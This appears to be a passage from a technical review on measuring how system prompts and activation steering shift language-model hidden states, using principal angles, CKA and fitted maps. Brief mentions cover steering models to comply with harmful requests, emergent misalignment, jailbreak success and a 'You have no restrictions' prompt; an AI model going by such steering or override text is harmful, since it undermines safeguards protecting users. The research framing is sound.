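Authors usually reduce the angles to one number. The table gives six such numbers for the worked case and for a pair of planes whose principal angles are both 37.8°.

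| Summary | Calculation | 0° and 60° | 37.8° and 37.8° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace overlap | average of cos² θ | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Average cosine | average of cos θ | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Average angle | average of θ | 30° | 37.8° |
| Largest angle | maximum of θ | 60° | 37.8° |
| Chordal distance | √(Σ sin² θ) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Geodesic distance | √(Σ θ²), in radians | 1.05 | 0.93 |

Subspace overlap is the same for both pairs of planes, although one pair shares a direction and the other shares none. Chordal distance is also the same for both, because for two subspaces of dimension k it equals √(k(1 − overlap)), as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*. Reporting it next to the overlap therefore adds no information. The average cosine and the average angle rank the two pairs in opposite orders of closeness.

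For two subspaces of equal dimension, the largest angle is the furthest that any vector in one can be from the other. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026) shows that its sine equals the spectral norm of the difference between the subspaces' projection matrices, a standard distance between subspaces. The largest angle can be 90° even when the subspaces mostly overlap. For example, two 10-dimensional subspaces that share nine directions and differ by 90° in the tenth have an overlap of 0.9.

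Geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path from one subspace to the other through the space of all subspaces of that dimension. Like chordal distance, it grows with the number of angles. Two angles of 30° give 0.74 and ten give 1.66, so distances computed at different ranks aren't comparable.

Papers also use "overlap" to mean different things. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* and Cai and colleagues use it for the average cosine, while Wang and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues use it for the average squared cosine. Listing all the angles avoids these problems, and with ten or twenty dimensions the list is short.

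### What the angles leave out

Principal angles weight all directions within a subspace equally, regardless of how much of the shift lies along each. The two steering subspaces below have the same principal angles to the prompt subspace but capture different shares of the four shifts.

| Steering vectors | Principal angles | Free share | Constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and (0, 1/2, √3/2, 0) | 0°, 60° | 0.52 | 0.36 |
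| e₂ and (1/2, 0, √3/2, 0) | 0°, 60° | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The second pair is better if the strength can be chosen separately for each query, because it contains e₂, along which the shifts are longest, but the first pair is better if the strengths are constant, because it contains the mean shift. The principal angles do not reflect either difference.

Principal angles ignore the length of a vector, as cosines do, but they also ignore its sign. A vector that makes answers more formal has the same principal angles to any prompt subspace as its opposite, which makes them less formal. Sign is also a problem when researchers turn a subspace back into a steering vector, because a singular value decomposition gives each direction an arbitrary sign. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* builds steering vectors from the leading directions of the shifts that fine-tuning causes, and makes all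 projections onto those directions non-negative before averaging them.

### A single steering vector

With one steering vector v of length 1, AᵀB becomes the column Aᵀv, whose only singular value is its length:

cos θ = |Aᵀv|

This is the length of the projection of v onto the prompt subspace, and its square is the fraction of v's squared length that lies in that subspace. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the length for this kind of comparison, while Cai and colleagues report the square. The same vector could therefore score 0.3 in one paper and 0.09 in the other.

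The projection measures how much of the steering vector lies in the prompt subspace, not how much of the prompt's shift lies along the steering vector. In the example, e₁ lies entirely in the plane of the shifts, so the angle is 0°, but it captures only 36% of their squared length. This asymmetry applies whenever the two subspaces have different dimensions. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) divides the sum of squared cosines by the smaller dimension, so an overlap of 1 means that the smaller subspace lies inside the larger. A single steering vector inside a 100-dimensional prompt subspace therefore has an overlap of 1, although the prompt also shifts the states in 99 other directions.

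*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) comes close to projecting a steering vector onto a prompt subspace. It splits each steering vector into a part inside and a part outside a subspace learned from the model's hidden states on 500 prompts, to reduce outside components that might make the text incoherent. This subspace differs from a prompt subspace because it describes where hidden states lie during ordinary use rather than how one prompt shifts them.

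### Rank and centering

Across the four queries, the shifts have a total squared length of 64 along e₂ and 36 along e₁. A prompt subspace of rank one is therefore spanned by e₂, and the steering vector e₁ is at 90° to it. At rank two the subspace also contains e₁, so the angle drops to 0°.

| Shift matrix | Rank | Prompt subspace | Angle to e₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncentered | 1 | e₂ | 90° |
| Uncentered | 2 | e₁ and e₂ | 0° |
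| Centered | 1 (the maximum) | e₂ | 90° |

After centering, the four shifts span only one direction. Software can still return a second direction, but it is arbitrary because the centered shifts have no component along it. In general, a centered subspace can contain the direction of the mean shift only if the amount of shift in that direction varies between queries. If a prompt shifts the activations by the same vector for every query, as a constant steering vector does, centering reduces all the shifts to zero.

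Rank also matters when the subspaces differ in dimension. Wang and colleagues truncate both to the smaller rank before comparing them. In the example, a rank-one steering subspace would then be compared with only the leading prompt direction, giving an overlap of 0 instead of the 1 obtained without truncation.

The leading direction can also change abruptly. If the prompt shifted the first entry by 5 instead of 3, the squared length along e₁ would be 100, e₁ would become the leading direction, and the rank-one angle to the steering vector would jump from 90° to 0°. The jump happens as the shift passes 4, where both directions account for the same squared length. One can reduce the risk of such a jump by placing the cutoff where the singular values drop sharply, or by repeating the comparison at several ranks.

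Cai and colleagues compared the 20 leading centered directions of Qwen3-4B's hidden states with and without steering, one layer after the steered layer. The average cosine stayed close to 1 for steering in lower and middle layers, where a fixed vector recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning. It fell for steering closer to the output, where a fixed vector worked less well. The subspaces changed least where steering worked best because a vector that moves all states by about the same amount mainly shifts their mean, which centering removes, and barely changes how they vary. Cai and colleagues measured the shift in the mean separately.

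Other preprocessing also matters. Sharma and colleagues removed directions related to the model's decision before comparing the subspaces for different behaviors. The number of directions removed changed the overlaps but not the ordering of the relationships between behaviors, so the ordering may be more trustworthy than any single value.

### Overlap by chance

The average overlap of two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space is k/d, which is also the share of a shift that one such subspace captures by chance. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces in 4,096 dimensions have an overlap of about 0.002. The average cosine of their principal angles is much higher, about 0.04, so the baseline has to use the same summary statistic as the measurement.

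Random subspaces are close to perpendicular by any of these measures. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean principal angle of about 88.7° between random low-rank subspaces in roughly 4,000 dimensions. An angle of 80° would look like a poor match, but it would still indicate much closer alignment than expected by chance.

Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, which can make these baselines too low. If most of the variation lies in 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated 10-dimensional subspaces drawn from those 100 have an average overlap of 0.1. This is about 40 times the k/d baseline, for reasons unrelated to the behavior under study.

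*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) shows that beating the random baseline can mean little. The paper compares four-dimensional persona subspaces across medicine, code, finance and sports in a model with 5,120-dimensional hidden states. Their average overlap was 0.513, about 657 times the chance level. But across the same domains, topic subspaces overlapped by 0.455 and style subspaces by 0.801. A comparison with random subspaces alone would not have revealed that personas overlapped only somewhat more than topics and clearly less than styles.

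The error can also go in the other direction. Cai and colleagues projected their trained steering vectors onto the leading 10% of components of the base model's hidden states. A random direction would have 10% of its squared length in that subspace, but the steering vectors had only 1% to 2%. When they confined the vectors to the leading 30% of components, steering no longer recovered the gain. These vectors reproduce the effects of training, not of a prompt, so the result may not carry over to prompts, but it suggests that a subspace built from the leading components of whole hidden states can miss directions that matter for behavior.

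A better baseline is the subspace of an unrelated prompt, computed from the same queries with the same rank and centering. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* uses subspaces from independently trained models alongside random ones. Splitting the queries in half and comparing the two resulting prompt subspaces gives an estimate of the highest overlap one could expect, since sampling noise alone will keep that overlap below 1.

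### Measured overlaps

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. They concluded that the model adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. For months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, they trained subspaces of up to 16 dimensions that carry the inputs or the answer. Replacing a state's component in such a subspace with the one from another question should change the model's answer predictably.

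They then averaged the cosines of the principal angles between tasks and compared the results with those for 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces. The answer subspaces overlapped far more than the random pairs around layers 16 to 20. The input subspaces also overlapped well above chance just before the main computation in layer 18.

The random baseline is probably too low. Training started each subspace within the leading components that explain at least 90% of the variance, so subspaces for different tasks may have shared directions from the start. Interventions give better evidence for a shared mechanism. When the researchers transplanted components from addition questions into questions about months, the model often gave the month that the sum predicts.

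Wang and colleagues used overlaps to test whether fine-tuning moves the subspace linked to a behavior. They selected feed-forward units in Llama-3.1-8B associated with repetitive text or sycophancy and took the leading directions of their activations. After direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the average overlap with the original subspace was 0.939, with a mean angle of 7.64°. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the average overlap was 0.745, with a mean angle of 25.07°.

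Comparing the overlap with the mean angle shows how evenly the directions turned. For supervised fine-tuning that increased repetition, the overlap was 0.693 and the mean angle was 27.78°. If every angle had been 27.78°, the overlap would have been 0.78, so some directions must have turned much further than others.

The chance level is also far higher than in a full hidden state, because the subspaces for repetition lie in a space of only 26 selected units. In the base model, nine directions explained 90% of the variance in that space, and two random nine-dimensional subspaces of a 26-dimensional space have an average overlap of 0.35. An overlap of 0.693 is still well above that, but much less remarkable than it would be in 4,096 dimensions. Despite the rotation, the original subspace separated repetitive from normal text 94% as well as the fine-tuned model's own subspace in the same run.

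Neither study compares a prompt with steering, and there seems to be no published measurement of the principal angles between a subspace of prompt-induced shifts and a subspace of steering vectors. Cheng and Kriegeskorte instead fit maps between states under different instructions, and Heyman and Vandeputte use relative errors and cosines.

Heyman and Vandeputte compared the sycophancy vectors that different training methods produced for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Methods that steer at every layer produced vectors with low cosines to one another, even at layers where the steered states were close to the prompted ones. The vector added at one layer is only part of the shift there, because the states already carry the effects of steering at earlier layers. To make the missing measurement for steering at several layers, it would therefore make more sense to compare the prompt subspace with the leading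 directions of the accumulated steering shifts (steered states minus unsteered states) than with the span of the vectors.

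## Centered kernel alignment and its insensitivity to constant shifts

Cosines, captured variance and principal angles all compare directions, whereas centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether queries with similar hidden states in one run also have similar hidden states in another. Researchers mostly use CKA to compare different networks, and some now use it to measure the effect of a prompt. It suits steering less well, because adding the same vector to every hidden state does not change CKA.

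### Definition

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proposed CKA for comparing the layers of neural networks. Let X and Y hold the hidden states of the same n queries in two runs, with one row per query. The linear version, which almost everyone uses, takes three steps.

1. Center both matrices by subtracting the average row from every row.
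2. For each matrix, make an n-by-n table of the dot products between its centered rows. Call the tables K and L. An entry is positive if two queries lie on the same side of the average and negative if they lie on opposite sides.
3. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and normalize:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the cosine between the two tables, each flattened into a vector. It can't be negative, because the numerator equals the sum of the squared dot products between the columns of centered X and the columns of centered Y.

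In the example with four queries, the unprompted states already average to zero. The table for the unprompted states has 4 on the diagonal, −4 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and 0 elsewhere. The table for the prompted states has 20 on the diagonal, 12 for the pairs 1–2 and 3–4, and −16 elsewhere. The products of matching entries sum to 128, so CKA = 128/√(128 × 4224) = 0.17. The score is low because queries 1 and 2 are opposites without the prompt but close neighbors with it.

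Rotating all the states of one run leaves their dot products unchanged, so it does not change CKA. Multiplying all the states by c multiplies every dot product by c², which cancels in the normalization, so uniform scaling does not change CKA either. These properties suit comparisons between two separately trained networks, whose units have no common order, better than comparisons between a prompted and a steered run of the same model. Later layers depend on particular directions, so a rotated set of hidden states would generally produce different text.

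### Why a constant vector has no effect

Suppose steering adds the vector v to every row. The average row x̄ then also moves by v, so

(xᵢ + v) − (x̄ + v) = xᵢ − x̄

The centered matrix is the same as before, and so is every CKA computed from it.

CKA between the steered and the unprompted states is therefore 1 for any vector. In the example, CKA between the steered and the prompted states stays at 0.17, even though steering with e₁ at strength 3 removes 36% of the squared distance to the prompted states. A strength of 300 or a vector pointing in the wrong direction would give the same two CKA values, so CKA can't distinguish a good vector from a useless one at the layer where steering adds a constant vector.

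The proof requires that every row receives the vector. If the rows are tokens and steering changes only some of them, CKA can fall a long way. Treating the four rows of the example as tokens, adding 3e₁ to the last two lowers CKA with the unsteered states to 0.78, and adding 10e₁ lowers it to 0.11. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, derive the general limit as part of the rows moves further and further away:

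CKA → ρ/(1 − ρ) × |average of the unmoved rows|² / average |xᵢ|² × √D

Here ρ is the fraction of rows that stay in place, and D is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the states effectively occupy. This limit is expected to be small in practice. At the same layer, one steering vector can therefore score 1 if the matrix contains only steered tokens, or nearly 0 if it also includes unsteered ones.

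### Where CKA is informative

CKA between steered and unsteered runs can be informative at later layers. If every layer applied one fixed linear map to each state, a constant shift would remain constant across inputs and CKA would stay at 1. But attention, normalization and the feed-forward networks respond differently to different states, so a value below 1 means that steering has affected some inputs differently from others. To test whether the effect resembles the prompt's, one can check whether CKA at that layer is higher between the steered and prompted runs than between the unsteered and prompted runs.

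CKA also reflects the part of a shift that varies by input. Suppose steering in the example adds 4e₂ to queries 1 and 2 and subtracts it from queries 3 and 4. CKA with the prompted states is now 1, although every steered state still lacks the common shift (3, 0, 0, 0) and the captured share is only 0.64. The distance between the two average states is worth reporting alongside CKA, because centering removes it.

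One can also apply CKA to two matrices of shifts, so that the queries' own content, which both runs share, no longer raises the score. But CKA's invariance to rotation then becomes a bigger problem. A steering method that moved the four queries by 4, 4, −4 and −4 along e₄ would have a CKA of 1 with the prompt's shifts, even though those vary along e₂, which is orthogonal to e₄. For constant steering, the centered shifts at the steered layer are all zero, so CKA is undefined.

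### Procrustes distance, representational similarity analysis and canonical correlation

Three other indices often appear beside CKA.

Procrustes distance measures the difference that remains between two sets of states after centering both, usually scaling them to equal size, and rotating one to fit the other as closely as possible. The fitted rotation can also describe what a prompt does. The similarity form of Procrustes uses the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, where X and Y are the centered matrices, while CKA uses the sum of the squares of those values.

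Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. For each run, it builds a table of the dissimilarities between all pairs of inputs, then correlates the two tables. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds weighted sums of the columns of X that correlate best with weighted sums of the columns of Y.

| Index | Ignores a common shift | Ignores rotation and uniform scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | Unprompted vs prompted |
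|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0.17 |
| Procrustes similarity, centered and scaled | yes | yes | no | 0.45 |
| RSA with squared distances | yes | yes | no | −1 |
| RSA with cosines | no | yes | no | −1 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The scores in the last column all describe the same eight hidden states. CCA gives 1 because the prompted states still contain everything that varied in the unprompted ones, and the new variation along e₂ doesn't count against them. RSA gives −1 because it uses only pairs of different queries, and the most similar pairs without the prompt are the least similar with it. (There are only two distinct values in each table here, so the correlation has to be 1 or −1.)

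Only the RSA score with cosines can change when a constant steering vector is added to all the states, because moving them away from the origin changes the angles between them. In the example, steering raises the cosine between the states of queries 1 and 2 from −1 to 0.38. On the other four indices, the steered and unprompted states score the same against the prompted states.

Kornblith and colleagues prove that an index unchanged by any invertible linear map can't distinguish between matrices that have linearly independent rows and at least as many columns as rows. CCA is such an index, so with 250 queries and 4,096 dimensions it would give a perfect score to almost any pair of hidden-state matrices.

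Their experiments with image classifiers also favored CKA. They trained ten copies of a small network from different random starting points and checked whether each layer was most similar to the corresponding layer in another copy. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, and CCA at most 10.6%. The advantage disappeared in transformers, where CCA identified 95.2% of the layers after the residual connection and linear CKA identified 73.6%. That comparison used over 75,000 tokens, which gave CCA far more rows than columns.

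Agreement between these indices is weak confirmation when they share the same invariances. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), RSA and CKA usually rise and fall together, and a high linear CKA implies a high scaled Procrustes similarity. But the measures can disagree on basic findings, such as whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*).

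### Dominant directions and manipulation

CKA gives the most weight to the directions in which the states vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show that it resembles CCA with each pair of principal components weighted by the product of their variances. A single unusual token can therefore determine the result. Suppose we add a fifth token to the example, with the state (0, 0, 20, 0), and the prompt moves it only by the common shift (3, 0, 0, 0). CKA between the unprompted and prompted states rises from 0.17 to 0.98, although the other four tokens shift as before. Attention sinks are tokens of this kind. An outlier present in only one run lowers CKA instead, and Davari and colleagues prove that moving one point far enough brings CKA close to zero.

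CKA gives little weight to low-variance components, even when they matter to the model. Davari and colleagues cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing these components hardly changed CKA but clearly reduced the accuracy of classifiers trained on the hidden states. This could affect steering, because the steering vectors that Cai and colleagues trained lay almost entirely outside the leading components. Changes along those vectors might not show up in CKA even if those changes varied by input.

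CKA can also be changed almost at will without changing what a network does. Davari and colleagues retrained an image classifier to keep its outputs while its layers took on a chosen pattern of CKA values. Accuracy was 85.9% originally, 85.5% after they made all layers similar to one another, and 85.4% after they made them dissimilar. They also produced a map of CKA values that looked like a Christmas tree. In one retrained network, the optimization had moved a group of points from a single class far from the rest, as their theorem would suggest.

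Deliberate manipulation is an unlikely source of error here because people don't tune prompts to produce misleading CKA values. But the experiment shows that a CKA value doesn't determine function, and Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures.

### Small samples

With few rows and many columns, CKA is high even for unrelated data. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random matrices. If both have N rows and P columns, it simplifies to

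CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

With 20 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the CKA between two sets of random vectors is 0.995. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so each set's table of dot products has nearly equal diagonal entries and relatively tiny entries elsewhere. Any two such tables nearly match, apart from overall scale, which CKA ignores.

The effect also appears in real data. Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain scans of people viewing the same 720 images. Shuffling the images in the brain data, which destroys any true correspondence, lowered the ordinary CKA only slightly.

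Hidden states don't fill their 4,096 dimensions evenly, so 0.995 is a worst case. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ties the chance level to a layer's effective dimension rather than its width. If 20 tokens vary mostly within 10 dimensions, the same formula gives about 0.32.

The usual correction is debiased CKA, which leaves out the diagonal entries, where each input is compared with itself, and adjusts the centering to match. Its chance level is zero, and shuffling Murphy and colleagues' data gave values close to that. It ranges from −1 to 1 and can differ a lot from ordinary CKA in small samples. For the four queries it gives −1 instead of 0.17, because the sum of 128 in ordinary CKA consisted of 320 from the diagonal entries and −192 from the rest.

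Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, refine the correction by shuffling the rows many times, setting to zero any score that shuffled data could easily reach, and rescaling the rest. If a study reports the best match among many pairs of layers, they also take the best match in the shuffled data, since a maximum over more pairs is higher by chance. This correction is less useful for comparing prompts, because two runs of one model on the same text will easily score higher than shuffled data. As with principal angles, an unrelated prompt makes a better baseline.

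Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* that debiased CKA is too low when researchers record only a sample of the units, and they also correct for this. The problem is serious for brain recordings but seems avoidable in language models, where every coordinate of a hidden state is available.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that neither CKA nor the squared Procrustes distance has an unbiased estimator. They propose using the unnormalized distance between the two centered tables, because its square can be estimated without bias. This distance keeps the scale that CKA discards, but it also relies on centering, so it is zero between steered and unsteered states whenever steering adds the same vector to every state.

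### Twenty system prompts in seventeen models

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to study system prompts, the instructions a developer places before the user's message. They tested 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 queries and 20 system prompts. For each query, they computed the CKA between its tokens' hidden states with and without the system prompt, then averaged over queries. They counted a layer as affected if the average fell below 0.95. Split-half comparisons under identical prompts gave a CKA of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations lower.

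| Type of system prompt | Example | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | answer in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | a physics professor | 26.2% |
| Safety | never provide harmful information | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The gap between persona and safety prompts also appeared in the largest models, at 81.5% against 9.1% in LLaMA-3.1-70B and 33.0% against 5.1% in Qwen-2.5-72B. Averaged over all prompts, the affected share ranged from 3.6% in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

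Usama and Chang then trained linear classifiers to identify the prompt type from the difference between the prompted and unprompted hidden states. Average accuracy was 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance, and it exceeded 85% at every layer of the 14 smaller models. They conclude that safety prompts are detectable throughout the models but barely change the computation, and offer this as an explanation for why jailbreaks succeed.

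A constant shift would produce the same results. The rows of each matrix are the tokens of one query, so if a safety prompt added one vector to all of them, CKA would be 1 and no layer would count as affected. The classifiers would still succeed, because that vector is the difference they receive as input. A steering vector also makes this kind of change, and Usama and Chang cite earlier work in which a single direction controls refusal. A CKA near 1 therefore doesn't show that a safety prompt does little.

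Their other checks don't settle the matter, because both rely on E, the difference between the two centered matrices, and centering removes any shared shift. They prove that, for small changes, 1 − CKA is at most about 2|E|²/|XᵀX|, where X is the centered unprompted matrix and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. They also find that the size of E at the middle layer predicts the share of affected layers well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.95 within each model.

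Across Usama and Chang's measurements, CKA had a correlation of 0.99 with Procrustes distance, which normally involves the same centering, and 0.03 with the cosine between the flattened matrices of hidden states. They treat the cosine as a negative control because it doesn't capture how the tokens are arranged. But the cosine can respond to a shared shift, which CKA ignores, and this difference may partly explain the low correlation. The low correlation may equally reflect a few very large coordinates that dominate the cosine.

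Real safety prompts probably don't shift every token by exactly the same amount. Heyman and Vandeputte found very uneven shifts for sycophancy prompts, though they looked at answers, not queries. Averaging the difference vectors over each query's tokens would show how large the shared part of the shift is, and Usama and Chang already have the hidden states to compute this.

The choice of queries could also explain the low figure for safety. The queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions, so an instruction to refuse requests about violence or hacking rarely applies, while a Shakespearean persona applies to every answer. Harmful requests would test the safety instruction more fairly.

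The uncorrected formula can also be biased when a query has few tokens. This bias probably doesn't explain the gap between persona and safety, because all prompts were tested on the same queries. However, the bias makes the comparison between models less reliable, because their hidden states differ in effective dimension.

Usama and Chang also compared safety prompts with a permissive one ("You have no restrictions"). The curves of CKA by layer had an average correlation of 0.997, and they infer from this that both kinds of instruction use the same pathways. But CKA with the unprompted states doesn't show the direction of a prompt's effect. If the prompt in the example lowered the second entry for queries 1 and 2 and raised it for queries 3 and 4, its CKA would still be 0.17. Two prompts with opposite effects at the same layers can therefore have identical curves.

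To test whether the affected layers matter for behavior, the researchers replaced the prompted hidden states at five layers with unprompted ones and measured what fraction of the output still looked like code. In 16 of the 17 models, replacing the five layers with the lowest CKA changed this fraction more than replacing the five with the highest. This is good evidence that CKA can help locate layers where a prompt matters. But the replacement removes the shared part of the shift along with the rest, so it doesn't show which part changed the output. All ten test queries also asked for Python code, so the test doesn't cover refusals. Layer depth could also contribute to the difference, since a model may recover from a replacement in an early layer by attending to the prompt again in later layers.

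The share of affected layers had a rank correlation of 0.761 with the diversity of a model's outputs, measured by how few words its answers under different prompts had in common. Models whose hidden states rearranged more under prompts also tended to vary their answers more. Because each data point is a model, the correlation doesn't show whether, within one model, the prompts with the lowest CKA change behavior the most.

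Usama and Chang predict that activation steering would affect more layers than any wording of a system prompt, but they haven't tested this. If steering adds a constant vector to every token, the steered layer can never count as affected, but later layers could to the extent that their response to the vector varies across tokens.

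## Which kinds of transformation a prompt applies

Another way to compare prompted and unprompted states is to fit a map from one to the other and see how complicated it has to be. The prompt acts like a steering vector if adding one vector to every unprompted state gives the prompted states. If the map also has to rotate the states or mix their coordinates, no constant vector can reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer.

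### Five classes of map

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fit five classes of map, from the simplest to the most flexible. In the table, x is an input's hidden state under one prompt, y is its hidden state under another, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y over inputs.

| Class | Formula | Fitting procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | x + b | b = ȳ − x̄ |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | ȳ + c(x − x̄)Q | Q from a singular value decomposition, c by least squares |
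| Rotation and axis scaling | ȳ + (x − x̄)QD | the same Q, then one least-squares factor per coordinate |
| Affine | ȳ + (x − x̄)M | ridge regression |
| Nonlinear | ȳ + g(x − x̄) | training a network g with one hidden layer of 512 units |

Q is a rotation or reflection, which preserves distances between states, and the number c scales the whole cloud. D stretches each coordinate by its own factor. M can be any matrix, so an affine map can also mix coordinates, for example by adding twice the third entry to the second. Ridge regression is least squares with a penalty on large entries of M.

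The score for a map f is

R² = 1 − Σ|yᵢ − f(xᵢ)|² / Σ|yᵢ − xᵢ|²

R² is the captured share, computed with a general map in place of a steering vector. For a translation, b is the mean shift, so R² equals the largest share that any constant vector can capture, which is 0.36 in the example with four queries.

Predicting each query from the mean shift of the other three lowers this to −0.14. Cheng and Kriegeskorte had at least 800 inputs to fit each map, so holding out data hardly affects their translations.

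The more flexible maps don't help much in the example either, until the last one:

| Class | R² in the example | R² in a variant |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Rotation and axis scaling | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Affine | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Nonlinear | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The prompt raises the second entry for queries 1 and 2, whose unprompted third entries are 2 and −2, and lowers it for queries 3 and 4, whose fourth entries are 2 and −2. No linear function of the unprompted state produces these changes, but a quadratic function can, by adding the square of the third entry to the second entry and subtracting the square of the fourth.

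In the variant, the unprompted second entry is 1 for queries 1 and 2 and −1 for queries 3 and 4. The prompt causes the same shifts as before. The prompted second entries are now 5 and −5, so multiplying the unprompted ones by 5 is enough to produce them.

The shifts are identical in the two columns, so every cosine or captured share between them and a steering vector is identical too. Unlike these measures, the fitted maps show how simple a rule is enough to predict the query-specific part of the shift from the unprompted state. A steering method's ability to reproduce that part without access to the prompt depends on how simple that rule is.

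### Steering methods of each class

Difference in means is a translation. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) justified it in *Representation Surgery* by showing that, among all affine maps that give one group of states the same average as another, this translation changes the states least. If the map must also match the two groups' covariances, the best choice is one they call MiMiC, which reduces to the translation when the covariances are already equal. *MidSteer* (2026) also derives an affine map, for turning chosen concepts into others.

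Rotations are rarer. *Rotate2Think* (2026) uses a small set of correctly solved problems to fit a rotation that maps the average embedding of a question to the model's states while it reasons. The method applies this rotation to a new question and inserts the result into the context as one extra token, instead of modifying existing states as steering usually does.

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a nonlinear method that moves each state towards nearby examples of the wanted behavior and away from nearby examples of the unwanted one. The method was designed for cases like the four-query example, where the prompted states form two clusters, with second entries of 4 and −4, and adding a constant vector sends every query to the empty region between them. The prompted state nearest to query 1 is its own counterpart (at a squared distance of 25,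 against 33, 33 and 41 for the others), so the method's first step would move the second entry in the right direction.

In tests on getting models to comply with harmful requests, the kernel method beat a constant vector on Gemma and Qwen models and matched it on Llama. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) steers along curved paths instead. On synthetic data, its method outperformed a straight path mainly when the data lay on a strongly curved surface.

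These results compare steering methods by behavior or by distance to a target class. They suggest that steering can improve on constant vectors, but a better steering method doesn't have to resemble anything a prompt does.

### Measurements in six models

Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted all five classes at every layer of three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also take images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B). They used three sets of texts and three sets of images, each with 1,000 to 1,920 items that vary in two attributes. One set consists of short stories that combine eight emotions with eight topics.

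The prompts were three kinds of question. Open questions asked for an attribute of the item ("What emotion does this text express?"), specific questions asked about a single value ("Does this text express joy?"), and irrelevant questions had nothing to do with the item. The study combined them into six kinds of pair, such as topic to emotion, joy to sadness, or irrelevant to open. The hidden states changed most in pairs that started from an irrelevant question and least in pairs of specific questions about the same attribute.

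Translation contributed most to the held-out R², followed by the step to an affine map. Rotation with uniform scaling came third, and axis scaling and the nonlinear network each added a similarly small amount. The order was the same for all six kinds of pair. The later contributions tended to grow with depth and peaked in the final layers.

Translation dominates in early layers, perhaps because all the measurements come from the last token of the input. That token is the same for every item, and in early layers its state has had little chance to pick up information specific to the text or image.

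In its early layers, OPT relied less on translation than Llama and Qwen did, and more on rotation, scaling and nonlinear maps. In its middle layers, affine maps contributed more. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that Llama and Qwen represent an instruction with a simpler, lower-dimensional code. The comparison can't separate this explanation from others, because OPT is also the smallest of the three models, the only one without instruction tuning, and the only one that received its inputs in a plain question-and-answer template.

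Maps fitted with a paraphrase of the emotion question predicted Llama's states under the original question almost as well as maps fitted with the original, except in the earliest layers. Changing the data had a larger effect than rewording the question. When the researchers fitted Llama's maps on the stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, the contribution of translation fell markedly in deeper layers. A mean shift can therefore depend quite strongly on the texts used to estimate it.

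The fitting procedure probably understates the affine contribution. A translation leaves the content of each state intact by construction, but the ridge regression must learn to reproduce that content from at most 1,536 examples, in states with thousands of entries. It also discards any part of a new state outside the span of the training states. Fitting the shift y − x instead of y would avoid both problems, since the penalty would then pull the map towards a translation.

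The small nonlinear contribution is also weaker evidence against nonlinear structure than it looks. A network with 512 hidden units can't reproduce every linear map between states with 4,096 entries, so the last class doesn't contain the one before it. The network may have been too small, or had too little data, to find some of the nonlinear structure.

### How much the shifts vary between words

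A study of single words shows more concretely how much of a prompt's effect a constant vector can describe. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: ...") and in five others that direct attention to properties such as the word's category or sensory qualities. They then computed how the activation at the word's position shifted relative to the neutral sentence.

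The first principal component of the shifts explained only 7% to 15% of their variance, and Hu and colleagues conclude that no single direction dominates. But if they centered the shifts before computing the components, as is usual, the components leave out the mean shift.

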